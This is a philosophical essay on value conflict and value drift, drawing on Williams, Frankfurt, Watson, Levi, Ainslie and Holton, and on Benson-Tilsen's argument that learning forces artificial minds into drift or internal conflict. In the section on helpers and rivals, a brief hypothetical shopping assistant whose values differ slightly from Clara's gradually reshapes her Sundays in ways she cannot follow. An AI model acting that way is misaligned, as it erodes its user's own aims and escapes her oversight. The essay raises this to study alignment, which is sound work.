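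Settling a question of belief can also leave a conflicting intuition behind. Knobe has begun to form a view about whether the woman broke the rule, yet he still has intuitions on both sides. But a person who is sure of the answer can ignore the leftover intuition, as she would an optical illusion, without losing anything. When Clara refuses the roast, she does lose something, because she wanted to share the meal.

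Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. The objection is fair, because someone who can take only one of two banknotes and chooses a £50 note over a £20 note had a reason to take the £20 note but has nothing to regret. The missing step is probably that regret makes sense when the chosen option does nothing for the value that lost. The £50 note gives her everything the £20 note would have given her, whereas a plate of lentils gives Clara none of what she wanted from lunch with her parents.

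Regret after a choice is better evidence that the agent still holds the outweighed value than that she was undecided. The architect who has decided to put fire safety before beauty may still regret a staircase she had to give up, because she still values beauty.

### Frankfurt on which desires are the agent's own

Something can pull a person towards an action without being one of her values. Clara may refuse the roast and still crave it through the whole meal. If the craving is just something that happens to her, her struggle against it is not a conflict of values.

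Harry Frankfurt's answer, first published in 1971, relies on people having desires about their own desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting to want one, or wanting not to, is a second-order desire. The most important kind of second-order desire is what he called a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) explains that Frankfurt illustrated this with two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The other, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

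In Frankfurt's later terms, the unwilling addict "identifies" with one desire and treats the other as not his own. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, imagines a loving father who has a sudden urge to kill his son. The urge horrifies the father, and Frankfurt denies that it gives him even a weak reason to act. Frankfurt writes that when a person has a desire, "what it gives him is a problem", namely whether to accept it as his own.

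For Frankfurt, a person is wholehearted if the desires she identifies with don't conflict, and ambivalent if they do. Feldman and Hazlett (*In Defense of Ambivalence*) point out that a reluctant smoker can therefore be wholehearted about not smoking and still smoke. Clara is ambivalent only if she identifies with both her concern for hens and her wish to eat what her family eats.

Frankfurt also says that someone whose will is free has "synchronic coherence", or harmony among her desires at one time, while caring about something brings "diachronic coherence", or unity over time. Someone who cares about something wants to go on wanting it and will try to revive the desire if it starts to fade, whereas she wouldn't mind losing an idle desire to flick away a crumb. Ambivalence is a failure of synchronic coherence, and drift that an agent would have resisted is a failure of diachronic coherence.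 She could drift in this way while remaining wholehearted at every moment.

### The regress objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why second-order desires should have any special authority. They are only more desires, so adding them to a conflict increases "the number of contenders". Someone could care as little about which of her second-order desires wins as the wanton does about his first-order ones. If a third-order desire has to settle that conflict, a fourth-order desire must settle conflicts among third-order desires, and so on without end.

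Frankfurt had seen the difficulty in 1971 and replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, since it seems to be a refusal to consider desires of any higher order.

Rostbøll describes two later replies. In the 1980s Frankfurt compared decisive commitment to checking a sum. A person can always check her answer again, and then check the check. Stopping because she is bored would be arbitrary, but stopping is reasonable if she has no doubt left and believes that any further accurate check would give the same result. Similarly, a person can stop examining her desires when she finds no conflict or doubt among them. But people sometimes remain dissatisfied with what they have decided, so deciding isn't enough.

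Frankfurt then replaced the decision with satisfaction, meaning a lack of interest in changing one's desires. Satisfaction stops the regress because it isn't a further attitude that itself needs approval. But Rostbøll argues that a person who merely has no interest in changing looks very much like a wanton, and that we need to know how she came to be satisfied. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, adds that depression, boredom or laziness could produce the same lack of interest. Frankfurt insisted that the satisfied person has reflected on herself, though it is unclear how an absence of activity could count as reflection.

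I would be a mistake to dismiss the reply altogether, since it does end the regress.

But a person may be satisfied with a desire, in the sense that she doesn't resist it, without valuing what it is for. Someone indoctrinated by a cult could be perfectly satisfied with her desires. Frankfurt accepts this kind of consequence because he thinks a person's present effort to manage herself matters, not how she got there. His account therefore describes an agent's current attitude to her desires, but not whether she would once have dreaded having that attitude.

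### Watson on valuing and wanting

Watson's own account doesn't use the hierarchy. He thinks people usually begin by asking which action is most worth doing, not which desire they want to act on. To value something is to think it good, and this brings some desire for it. But people also have desires that don't come from any judgement about what is good. A woman suddenly feels like drowning her screaming child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in the act, so there is nothing in its favour to outweigh.

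Gary Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations behind her judgements about what to do, from her motivational system, the considerations that actually move her to act. The two overlap a great deal, since someone who was never moved at all by a supposed value wouldn't have it. When they conflict, he thinks the valuational system represents the agent's own standpoint.

A desire for the same thing can reflect a value in one person and not in another. Watson contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One thinks that sex has some value but that a celibate life has more, so his values conflict and he gives something up by abstaining. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in frustrating them, so he has no conflict between values.

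Unvalued desires are not always appetites, either. Someone's upbringing alone may make her feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family, even if she doesn't judge that she ought to stay. Clara's discomfort at refusing the roast could be like this. It is only a habit of guilt if she thinks on reflection that her parents have no claim on what she eats, but it reflects a second value if she thinks that sharing their food is part of being a good daughter.

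Watson identifies an agent's values with the ends and principles that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. This is more informative than Frankfurt's notion of satisfaction, but it favours people who can explain themselves. A man who has loved a football club for its own sake and arranged his weekends around it for forty years seems to value it, even if he can't defend it as part of a good life.

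Watson's account also doesn't settle conflicts inside the valuational system. He allows for "ultimate conflicts, irresolvable tensions" and is inclined to think that a person with a severe enough split has no standpoint.

### Whether ambivalence is a defect

In 1971 Frankfurt wrote that unresolved conflict among a person's second-order desires, if severe enough, "destroys him as a person". He later called ambivalence "a disease of the will". Levine's *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* gives the example of someone who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical.

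Feldman and Hazlett deny that people should aim to be wholehearted. They describe Sergio, who has been seeing David for a few months. The two dance, hike and cook together, but David groans when Sergio starts analysing the politics of an old television show. Part of Sergio wants to stay and part of him wants to leave. If Sergio has no other prospects and would be miserable alone, he may be better off staying with David and feeling torn than being wholeheartedly single. Feldman and Hazlett think such situations are common enough to count against wholeheartedness as a general guide to living well.

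Sergio would perhaps be even better off if he loved David wholeheartedly, but to get there he might have to stop caring about serious conversation. An agent can always end a conflict between values by dropping one of them. Doing so is itself value drift, and if both values were worth having, the agent gives up a lot for peace of mind.

Trying to disown one side can also make things worse. Peeters recounts the philosopher David Velleman's discussion of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. He acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred, so the two feelings never mixed and kept pulling him violently in opposite directions. Velleman concluded that the man suffered less from ambivalence than from something like Frankfurt's remedy for it. Frankfurt answered that rejecting a desire doesn't mean repressing it. He is right, so the case is stronger evidence against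 repression than against taking sides.

Justin Coates's *In Praise of Ambivalence* (2022) opposes a tradition, from Plato and Augustine to Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard, that treats ambivalence as a failure of agency. The tradition argues, in part, that an ambivalent person can't settle her will in the way autonomy requires. This objection has force if she can't act at all, but much less if she can act sensibly without first deciding which value matters more.

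### Levi on acting with a conflict unresolved

An agent whose values are settled has one ranking of her options. Isaac Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986) represents an agent in conflict by a set of permissible rankings. The set contains every way of evaluating the options that she hasn't ruled out, together with the compromises between them. An option is admissible if at least one ranking in the set puts it at the top.

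Suppose Clara scores three ways of handling Sunday lunch:

| Option | Score for animals | Score for family |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the roast | 0 | 10 |
| Refuse the roast | 10 | 0 |
| Take a very small slice | 4 | 4 |

Each permissible ranking gives a weight w to animals and 1 − w to family, where w is between 0 and 1. Eating the roast then scores 10(1 − w), refusing scores 10w, and the small slice always scores 4. Whatever w is, either eating or refusing scores at least 5, so the small slice is never best and Clara shouldn't choose it, even though it isn't the worst option by either of her values. If it scored 6 by both values, it would be best whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6, so it would be admissible.

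With two admissible options left, Clara can use a further consideration to choose, such as which has the less awful worst outcome. She can do this without treating that consideration as evidence of how much hens matter. In Bradley's model, an agent who makes up her mind loses some of her avatars, whereas Levi's agent can act and keep the whole set.

Clara's choices can therefore change while her values stay the same. She might eat the roast in March because her grandmother is visiting and refuse it in April because nobody will mind. Both options were admissible each time, although an observer might conclude that she had come to care more about animals.

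This freedom can leave an agent worse off. Suppose Clara accepts an invitation to a roast dinner, cancels it to help at the animal sanctuary, then cancels that to accept a later invitation to the same dinner with the chicken slightly burnt. Each exchange may be permissible on its own, but she ends up with a plainly worse dinner than the one she first accepted. She can avoid this by remembering what she has already turned down, but then she is guided by more than her ranking of the options in front of her.

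Levi and Williams also understand conflict differently. Levi thought that an agent in conflict suspends judgement between ways of evaluating her options, much as a scientist does between theories. Williams thought that both demands still apply in full. Levi's model is the better guide to what Clara may do on Sunday, but Williams better describes how she will feel afterwards.

### Ainslie on preferences that reverse

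The psychiatrist George Ainslie studied choices that reverse in a regular way as time passes. He found that people and animals discount delayed rewards steeply at short delays and much more gently at long ones. A simple formula for this pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, is

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, k measures how steeply the agent discounts, and V is what the reward is worth to her now. Suppose k is 1 per day and she can have either a reward of 50 on day 10 or a reward of 100 on day 13.

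| Day | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/11 ≈ 4.5 | 100/14 ≈ 7.1 |
| 5 | 50/6 ≈ 8.3 | 100/9 ≈ 11.1 |
| 8 | 50/3 ≈ 16.7 | 100/6 ≈ 16.7 |
| 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/5 = 20 |
| 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

She prefers the larger reward until day 8, when the two are worth the same to her, and then prefers the smaller one. Neither the formula nor k has changed. An agent who discounted by a fixed 20% a day would never reverse her preference, because three extra days would always multiply a reward's value by 0.8³ = 0.512, so the 100 would always be worth slightly more than the 50.

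Whether the first agent's preference has changed depends on how one describes the options. If they are "50 on day 10" and "100 on day 13", her ranking has reversed. If they are "50 now" and "100 in three days", she would have ranked them the same way on day 0. The second description is better for deciding whether her values have drifted, because it separates how she evaluates rewards from when she does so, and it shows that she is using the same rule on day 10 as on day 0.

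The formula by itself gives her one ranking at each moment, so it doesn't describe a conflict in the strict sense. Conflict arises because people can foresee their reversals and want to prevent them. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, some pigeons learned to peck a key that prevented them from later choosing a small, immediate reward over a larger, delayed one. The alcoholic who refuses to enter a bar does something similar. Ainslie described a person as containing short-range and long-range interests that bargain with one another.

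He thought personal rules help the long-range interests win. Suppose the agent will face the same choice four times, at ten-day intervals, and believes that whatever she chooses now, she will choose every time. On day 9, the four smaller rewards are together worth 25 + 4.2 + 2.3 + 1.6 ≈ 33.0 to her, and the four larger ones 20 + 6.7 + 4 + 2.9 ≈ 33.5. She now prefers to wait, although she would take the smaller reward if she considered only the first choice. Someone who watched her become more patient might think she had acquired a new value, but she has only started to treat each choice as a precedent.

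### Weakness of will and changing one's mind

A woman decides on Monday to drink nothing on Friday night because she has a race on Saturday morning. On Friday her friends open a bottle, and she drinks. On Saturday she thinks she should have kept to her plan.

Philosophers have traditionally called someone weak-willed if she acts against her own better judgement. Richard Holton argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that acting against one's judgement is a different failing, and that weakness of will is being too ready to revise a resolution. A resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to withstand temptations she expects. If the organisers cancel the race on Friday afternoon and the woman decides to drink after all, she has reasonably changed her mind. She is weak-willed if she revises her resolution because the wine smells good, since she formed it to resist that sort of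 temptation.

Holton's distinction applies even if the woman doesn't think on Friday that she is doing wrong. This is an advantage, because temptation often alters people's judgement as well as their desires. By nine o'clock she may sincerely believe that one glass will do no harm, or that she takes running too seriously. Watson had noticed this too, writing that some desires "color" a person's evaluations for as long as she has them, which makes it hard to identify her values. His test is what she would say in a cool moment, which would exclude Friday night.

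But if the woman's judgement has changed, keeping her resolution would mean doing what she now thinks is worse. Holton replies that she can rationally decline to reopen the question. A policy of not reconsidering resolutions under temptation will serve her better than judging each glass on its merits, and if she never reconsiders, she never reaches the judgement that would make abstaining look irrational. This helps her at eight o'clock, but it is less help at nine, once she has reconsidered and concluded that she should drink.

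Holton also assumes in his reply that the judgement she made on Monday deserves protection. But people make resolutions in distorted states too. If she swore off wine while badly hungover, or out of a passing disgust with her own body, the judgement she makes among friends on Friday might be the saner one.

Friday's drink fits at least three accounts of her values. She may have valued the race more than the party throughout and formed a convenient false belief about one glass. The two values may have been in conflict all week, with the wine making one of them more vivid. Or her ranking of them may have changed at nine o'clock and changed back by morning. We can't use Holton's distinction to decide between these accounts, because she could have been too ready to revise her resolution under any of them.

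## The argument that new understanding brings either drift or conflict

When Clara is torn over Sunday lunch, two values she already holds conflict. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment as TsviBT, argued in 2022 that learning can itself cause such conflict. He claimed that a mind that gains a great deal of new understanding has to accept either a lot of value drift or a lot of conflict.

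AI alignment is the attempt to build capable artificial minds that do what people want. Benson-Tilsen is concerned with machines that would come to understand far more than any person does, and whose designers would want to know how they would then behave. If learning that much always changed a mind's values or created something that competed with them, giving the mind good values at the start would not be enough. But he takes some of his examples from human life, and most of his reasons would apply to people too.

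He uses "values" broadly, to cover almost any control that parts of a mind exert, though he considers it a stretch to say that a thermostat has values. He admits that his usage is imprecise and hopes the resulting inconsistencies will show where better concepts are needed.

### Four kinds of new understanding

Benson-Tilsen sorts new understanding by how it relates to the rest of the mind, which he compares to a language:

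- Within the system ("endosystemic"): the new understanding fits in beside the old in the usual way, like a new word.
- Across the system ("diasystemic"): it consists of coordinated shifts in many existing parts, like a change in grammar.
- Alongside the system ("parasystemic"): it is tightly organised internally but only loosely connected to everything else, like scientific jargon or a dialect.
- Outside the system ("ectosystemic"): the mind has attached it without really integrating it, as when speakers of one language encounter another.

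One piece of learning can belong to more than one of these categories. If Clara learns that a certain farm keeps its hens in cages, the fact fits in with others she already knows. If she learns biochemistry for an exam and never connects it with her dinner, it stays separate from the rest of her thinking. If she follows an app that recommends meals for reasons she can't see, she relies on understanding that she doesn't have herself.

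Benson-Tilsen's example of cross-cutting understanding is the change from describing equations in sentences about "the desired quantity" to writing them in symbols, as in x² − x + 1 = 0. The new notation changed how people worked throughout mathematics.

He thinks cross-cutting understanding matters most because it changes the context in which everything else in a mind operates. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023), he compares this to rewriting one part of a computer program, which can change what another part does without anyone touching it. Similarly, an agent can keep a goal but act on it very differently after adopting a new way of making decisions.

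Before her course on farming, Clara ate chicken because its expected utility was 8, compared with 4 for lentils. Suppose she had instead taken a philosophy course that converted her to maximin, so that she judged each option only by its worst outcome. The worst outcome for chicken was a bird that suffered, with a utility of −10, so she would have eaten lentils even though her utilities and beliefs had not changed. Someone who had worked out what Clara wants, and had always predicted her lunches correctly, would have wrongly predicted chicken.

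### The dilemma

Benson-Tilsen states the dilemma in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. A mind can integrate new understanding to a greater or lesser degree.
2. If it integrates the understanding completely, its values shift.
3. If it hardly integrates the understanding at all, the understanding comes with a further source of agency, something else that pursues ends.
4. That further source of agency is in conflict with the original agent.
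5. So a mind that gains a great deal of new understanding has to accept a lot of drift or a lot of conflict.

He suggests calling the resulting pressure a "value drive", because continued creativity keeps pushing the agent's values to change.

His example of conflict is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. In principle, it could discover any pattern that a program can express. But the person running it would not understand the winning programs, and one of them might amount to an agent with aims opposed to hers.

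A simple calculation shows what the dilemma needs. Suppose that a mind gains 100 units of understanding and integrates a fraction i of them. Each integrated unit causes d units of drift, and each unintegrated unit causes c units of conflict. Drift and conflict don't really share a scale, but if they did, the total would be

100 × [i × d + (1 − i) × c]

If d is 0.5 and c is 0.4, the mind's total drift and conflict is 50 if it integrates everything, 40 if it integrates nothing and 45 if it integrates half. But if d is only 0.02, it can integrate everything with a total of 2. If c is close to zero, it can leave the understanding unintegrated with little conflict. The dilemma therefore holds only if integrating new understanding usually causes substantial drift and not integrating it usually causes substantial conflict.

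### Benson-Tilsen's reasons

One reason is that understanding steers other parts of the mind. To be useful, an understanding of electrical circuits has to supply predictions, designs or advice to parts of the mind that don't understand circuits. Those parts can't confirm that the advice doesn't favour a particular end. The mind could check by working out the laws of circuits from scratch, but this takes a lot of work and might not cover every choice that went into the original understanding.

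Applying or extending an understanding also requires agency. A computer can store a detailed model of a coffee cup, but the model alone doesn't enable it to pick the cup up, discuss it or learn more about it. Something also has to investigate new cases that the old understanding doesn't cover. When a person has an idea of her own, she supplies this agency herself, and it is roughly the agency she had before. But people learn most of what they understand from others, whose agency is new to them. Benson-Tilsen argues that if understanding arrived faster than a mind could integrate it, the agency that applied it would also have to be new.

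Another reason is that understanding sought for one goal also serves other goals. Scientists first studied radioactive materials out of curiosity and in the hope of abundant energy, and their discoveries made nuclear weapons possible. An agent that learns something for its own purposes may therefore help agents with other purposes succeed.

Searching for understanding indirectly can also produce agency. A person can have a program search for the solution to a problem without learning how the solution works. The harder the problem, the more the program has to discover, and the more likely it is to be able to keep making discoveries. Benson-Tilsen thinks that anything able to keep making discoveries almost without limit is a mind with its own agency.

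His last reason is that new understanding changes the concepts in which an agent states its values. There may be several ways to translate the old values into the new concepts, as in an ontological crisis. *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'* adds that an agent has to rework its preferences if it defined them in the old concepts or if they were strongly entangled with those concepts. Few of Clara's values depend on how she thinks about electrical circuits, but her concern for hens depends heavily on how she thinks about pain.

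Only the last reason directly concerns what happens to values when a mind integrates new understanding. The others mainly explain how understanding could add a source of agency or strengthen one.

### Control that isn't value

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its broad use of "values". When Clara learns her way around a new campus, this understanding controls where she walks, but she doesn't value the map in her head and may not care which path she takes. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the control inside an idea may involve no values, as when a computer sorts a list.

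If "values" covers all such control, complete integration changes a mind's values almost by definition, because understanding that didn't affect anything the mind did would hardly be integrated. If it covers only what an agent cares about for its own sake, integration might leave values unchanged, even though understanding steers what people do. For example, Clara's mental map might happen to lead her past the vegetarian café every day, and she might eat there more often without caring any more about hens. One part of a mind can't check another's advice, but this shows only that a bias could go unnoticed.

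Benson-Tilsen prefers the broad sense because a designer wants to know what an artificial mind will do to the world, and an unexpected effect could be just as harmful if the mind's fundamental preferences hadn't changed. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, he also suspects that there may be no clear line between values and understanding, especially in a mind that hasn't yet settled on what it is trying to achieve. This is plausible for a mind that is still forming, but if there is no such line, it is unclear what it would mean for that mind's values to drift.

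In the same essay, he describes an agent that fundamentally wants only one thing. It would use anything it learned to pursue that thing. An observer might not be able to predict any of its actions but could still predict the overall result, much as people could predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would win a game without knowing his next move. Such an agent could integrate all its new understanding without drift or conflict.

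Benson-Tilsen introduces this agent as a supposition and doubts that anyone knows how to build or recognise one. But if such an agent is possible, the dilemma applies at most to minds whose wants are less fixed or less separate from their understanding, which certainly include human minds.

### Using new understanding on the old agent's terms

Benson-Tilsen raises what may be the best objection to his own argument about concepts. He asks why an agent couldn't go on thinking in its old concepts, use its new understanding to find possible actions, and take only those whose consequences it could describe unambiguously in the old concepts. The agent would not have to decide which of the newly discovered possibilities were good.

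Suppose the neuroscientist who would replace "suffering" with several separate processes uses her theory to recommend ten changes to how a farm treats hens. For six changes, the theory predicts that the birds will stop pecking out their own feathers and will no longer have broken bones. Clara can see that this means less suffering, whatever suffering turns out to be. For the other four, the theory predicts more of one process and less of another, and Clara can't tell from her old concept of suffering whether the birds would be better off. She can support the six changes and take no position on the four without changing her values.

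People do something like this whenever they rely on an expert. Benson-Tilsen compares it to hiring a plumber, which he calls "possession by proxy". A householder can't follow the plumber's reasoning about a faulty valve, but she can tell whether water is still dripping on the floor.

This approach leaves Clara without guidance from the theory in four cases out of ten, and the proportion is likely to rise as the theory departs further from her old concepts. An agent that used only the clear recommendations could avoid drift, but perhaps only by wasting much of what it had learned. Another agent that accepted all ten recommendations might become far more effective. This difference matters much more if the two agents are competing than if Clara is only deciding which farm to buy eggs from.

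The approach also assumes that the old agent can tell when a description of the consequences is clear, even though that description comes from the theory or from the expert who understands it. A dishonest plumber can stop the drip in a way that will flood the house next winter, and the householder's test would not detect it. Clara would likewise need a way to discover which consequences the neuroscientist had left out. So the approach works best when she can observe the results for herself and other results can't easily go unnoticed.

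### How far integration reaches

An agent may also integrate new understanding thoroughly without changing what it cares about. Symbolic algebra, for example, changed how mathematicians worked throughout their subject, but it is hard to see why a mathematician who learned it would have to care less about her children or more about money. At most, she might come to value a new kind of elegance. Symbolic algebra is cross-cutting understanding by Benson-Tilsen's own standards, yet it seems to have left most people's fundamental preferences intact.

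He could answer that its integration was incomplete, since it never affected their feelings about their children. But if complete integration means that everything in the mind changes, then it changes values by definition. The important question is then how often minds need to integrate anything that completely.

New understanding alone may not force an agent's values to change, because the outcome may also depend on the agent's attitude. *Ambition, Openness, and Radical Novelty* describes a morally ambitious mind that meets a new dilemma and reworks its values to deal with it, while a less ambitious one prefers not to think about the problem. Two students could understand Rachels's article on eating meat equally well, and only one of them might let it affect what she cares about.

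Human experience gives some support to both sides. In another essay, Benson-Tilsen (2022) points out that people acquire or develop most of their values as they live. So gaining understanding and gaining values at least go together in a human life, although he doesn't show that one requires the other. A commenter in *It is not that human values are particularly stable* denies that people keep their values intact when their picture of the world changes, but accepts that they preserve something of their old values as they adjust them. That would be drift, though perhaps modest.

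In June 2024, Benson-Tilsen restated his concern without the dilemma. He wrote that a highly capable mind has a source of knowledge, which involves "deep change". In his argument, deep change brings strong pursuits of goals, and these pursuits act on every part of the mind, so nothing in it lasts unless something makes it last. One reader replied that the argument, particularly its claims about deep change, was not yet clear enough to analyse. The complaint is reasonable because the short version doesn't explain why a mind that changes deeply must contain many strong pursuits.

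When asked to explain deep change, Benson-Tilsen said he expects a growing mind to overturn the parts that people now regard as its core. He gave the example of a program that reasons by Bayesian updating. Its rules for updating beliefs might seem to be a stable core, since they stay the same while its beliefs constantly change, but he expects a growing mind to overturn rules like these too. The reader found it hard to believe that even an extremely capable mind would think it worthwhile to rebuild itself from the ground up repeatedly. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had no idea what happens in the limit, but guessed that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would become stable "in some important senses".

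This answer considerably weakens the dilemma. If the part of a mind that determines its effects eventually settles, later discoveries need not cause much drift, and the danger is limited to the period of growth. He has also written that he thinks he could decide never to torture anyone pointlessly and, if left to direct his own growth, would never change his mind. He expects this value to survive any amount of learning, though such a narrow prohibition leaves plenty of room for his other values to drift.

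A related dispute concerns whether learning has a fixed core. In *An Advent of Thought* (2025), Kaarel argues that working out how to think is an endless task, in which more always remains to be found than has been found. Steven Byrnes objects in a comment that a single finite, intelligible learning algorithm can find all these ways of thinking, and that human genes build such an algorithm into the brain. He adds that the algorithm's settings needn't be ideal. If better settings had let AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, reach the same level in 20 million games instead of 40 million, they would have saved only about twelve hours.

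Kaarel replies that adults have far more resources for doing mathematics than newborns do, so the inborn algorithm may explain less than Byrnes supposes. If people could reprogram themselves into any better system for doing mathematics, the algorithm they started with would not be fixed. Another commenter, TAG, says that being slow is different from being unable to form a hypothesis, since a chimpanzee shown all the evidence would still never think of general relativity.

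Byrnes may be right that a fixed algorithm can produce unlimited learning, but that would not keep an agent's values fixed. Clara and her father presumably learn by the same inborn mechanisms, but only one of them cares about hens. A mind could also switch to a faster way of learning because it wanted to keep pursuing the same ends. Someone arguing that deep change brings value drift would have to show that it changes the agent's ends.

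### Helpers and rivals

Understanding that a mind leaves almost entirely unintegrated doesn't necessarily belong to an agent. A textbook on a shelf contains a great deal that its owner doesn't understand, but it has no goals. Benson-Tilsen would reply that the textbook has no large effects until somebody uses it. That is true, but it limits his claim to understanding that is in use. Clara can avoid both drift and conflict by leaving the textbook closed, though she then misses whatever she might have learned.

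He doesn't give enough support for the claim that a second agent brings conflict. Two agents can want the same thing, or different but compatible things. The householder wants a dry floor and the plumber wants to be paid, and both can have what they want. The history of radioactivity shows that new understanding can help someone whose goals are dangerous, but not that everyone who gains from it will have such goals.

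Even agents that oppose each other may serve one purpose. One of Benson-Tilsen's own examples is a method of training AI systems in which one network produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each network improves by competing with the other, and this conflict helps produce the result the designer wanted.

In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's 2024 post, a reader argues that there is a very general pressure towards specialised parts, because enlarging a single mind eventually brings diminishing returns and it then works better to "specialize and trade", as cells do in a body. Benson-Tilsen doubts that dividing a mind into smaller agents explains agency, and compares it to explaining a car by treating each wheel as a smaller car. This is a good objection if the question is what an agent is. But the reader's examples still show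 that separate parts can cooperate for a long time, which casts doubt on the claim that they must conflict.

Benson-Tilsen's claim is much stronger for agents that are powerful and hard to check. Suppose Clara delegates all her shopping to an assistant that cares slightly more than she does about hens and slightly less about her family's enjoyment. They will hardly ever disagree if it buys only eggs, but if it plans every meal for ten years and she can't follow its reasons, it could gradually remove most of what she enjoyed about Sundays. Small differences between agents matter more as one of them takes over more decisions. For the artificial minds that concern Benson-Tilsen, it is therefore reasonable to fear conflict, even though it isn't inevitable.

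Two agents can also clash without either of them having a value conflict. Clara may disagree with her assistant while her own ranking of aims is settled. She is in conflict only if the new understanding gives her aims that she has no settled way to rank against her old ones, as happened to Jane halfway through her music class. Jane had integrated enough of the new outlook to be drawn to it, but not enough for it to replace the old one. Conflict within a mind may therefore be most likely when integration is partial, a case that Benson-Tilsen's dilemma barely covers.

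He seems to prefer integration. He ends the 2022 argument by saying that integrated understanding is probably desirable and that our values must somehow be compatible with it. If they are, an agent could endorse much of the drift that comes with learning, or the drift might be smaller than the dilemma suggests.

### Values spread through a mind

Whether integration affects an agent's values depends partly on where in the mind those values are. In *Ah Motiva 2* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen proposed that a human value consists of many parts of the mind together, rather than a separate component such as one concept or one plan.

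He describes friendship as partly a set of habits of attention. People notice a friend on the street more readily than an acquaintance, and noticing a friend who has been drifting away can revive the friendship. Some activities go better with that friend, so taking one up again brings the friend to mind. If someone forgot everything she knew about her friend, she might still feel warm toward him when she saw him, but the feeling would probably fade because nothing would draw her back into their old ways of being together.

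Reaching for blueberries is a harder case. Benson-Tilsen argues that a person's hands, or something else that plays their part, help make it true that she values blueberries, though her hands and eyes might seem only to carry out a value somewhere deep in her brain. He reasons that she can't value blueberries without being able to refer to them, and that she can refer to them only because she has some way of investigating the world. Her eyes have learned to pick out blueberries, and her brain's control of her hands depends on the shape of those hands.

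This conclusion goes further than the example supports. Something can be necessary for a value without being part of it. Clara needs oxygen to care about anything, but oxygen isn't part of her concern for hens. If she lost the use of her hands, she might want blueberries as much as before and ask somebody to pass them. Benson-Tilsen allows for this by saying that something else could play the same role. But then a value can survive the replacement of many of the things that support it.

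The example of friendship is more convincing, because it is hard to say what would remain of a friendship without the memories and habits. If values are spread through a mind in this way, new understanding that changes many parts of the mind at once is likely to affect some values. A person who learns to interpret everyone's behaviour as a bid for status might begin to notice different things about her friend, enjoy his jokes less and stop calling him, without deciding that he mattered less. She could also lose a value even if the new theory didn't change the concepts she used to state it.

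But the spread also protects values. In Benson-Tilsen's description, each part of a friendship helps keep the others directed at their purpose, so if one weakens, the others can restore it. The new theory might make her suspicious of her friend's jokes, but an afternoon repairing a bicycle together might restore her trust. Whether she drifts depends on how many of these parts the theory changes and how quickly. He also notes that people can store a value separately from these parts, for example by leaving themselves a trusted note that a certain person is a good friend. Such a note could give her a reason to rebuild the friendship, though it wouldn't recreate it by itself.

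People can also gain values by interpreting themselves. In another of Benson-Tilsen's examples, someone concludes that God gave her a voice so that she could sing. She now sees singing as a purpose rather than just one of the many things her voice could do. Her new understanding of an old ability produces a new value quite directly, but only because she already takes her abilities as signs of what she is meant to do. Someone who didn't think that way could learn that she has a fine voice and feel no call to use it. Benson-Tilsen calls whatever creates, removes or modifies values in this way a "metavalue", and value systematization is arguably another example.

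### Values that prescribe a process

Some values concern how to decide rather than what to bring about. Benson-Tilsen calls these "process values", and his main example is valuing parliamentary government. Someone who holds this value wants people to settle questions about laws and budgets, including questions nobody has thought of yet, by debate, negotiation and voting under agreed rules. Holding it doesn't commit her to any particular law or budget. He compares the parliament to a table, which supports many things without becoming part of them.

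This looks like a way out of the dilemma. Suppose Clara's family agrees to choose Sunday lunch by discussion and a vote, and Clara values this process for its own sake. In March, they choose chicken. In April, a cousin tells them about cultivated chicken, and they choose that instead. New understanding has changed the family's choice and the lunch Clara supports, but not her fundamental value. She didn't have to decide beforehand how good cultivated chicken would be, because she only needed to value the process the family would use to consider it.

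Benson-Tilsen thinks a process value can last only if it is "radically open", meaning the process can take in new ways of thinking as well as new facts. He imagines a parliament that can't understand a powerful new technology. Inside the chamber, everything seems under control because members can debate any topic somebody raises, while people who understand the technology take power elsewhere. Trying to suppress a new way of thinking would not help for long, because the parliament would need police who understood it well enough to recognise it.

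The warning assumes that the people with the new technology have different aims and no reason to give up power to the parliament. That is often true in politics, but it is the same assumption of rivalry that the dilemma depends on. If these people also valued parliamentary government, they might explain the technology to the members and accept the result of the vote.

A process value can also conflict with an agent's other values. Clara wants the family to decide together, but she also cares about hens. If the family votes for roast chicken from a factory farm, she has to choose between respecting the result and refusing to eat. She could avoid this only by caring about nothing except the process, or by always ranking it first. Hardly anyone does either, since most people would refuse to carry out some votes.

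New understanding can also affect the concepts that define the process. Suppose five people govern themselves by majority vote, and a proposal passes by three votes to two. Then they learn how to copy minds, and one of the two who lost makes two copies of herself. If each copy counts as a member, the losing side now has four votes against three. If she and her copies share one vote, it still loses. The rule "one member, one vote" had never settled how to count copies, because every member had been one person with one mind. Whoever decides has to choose what the old rule will mean, and the five people can't simply vote on it, because they disagree about who may vote.

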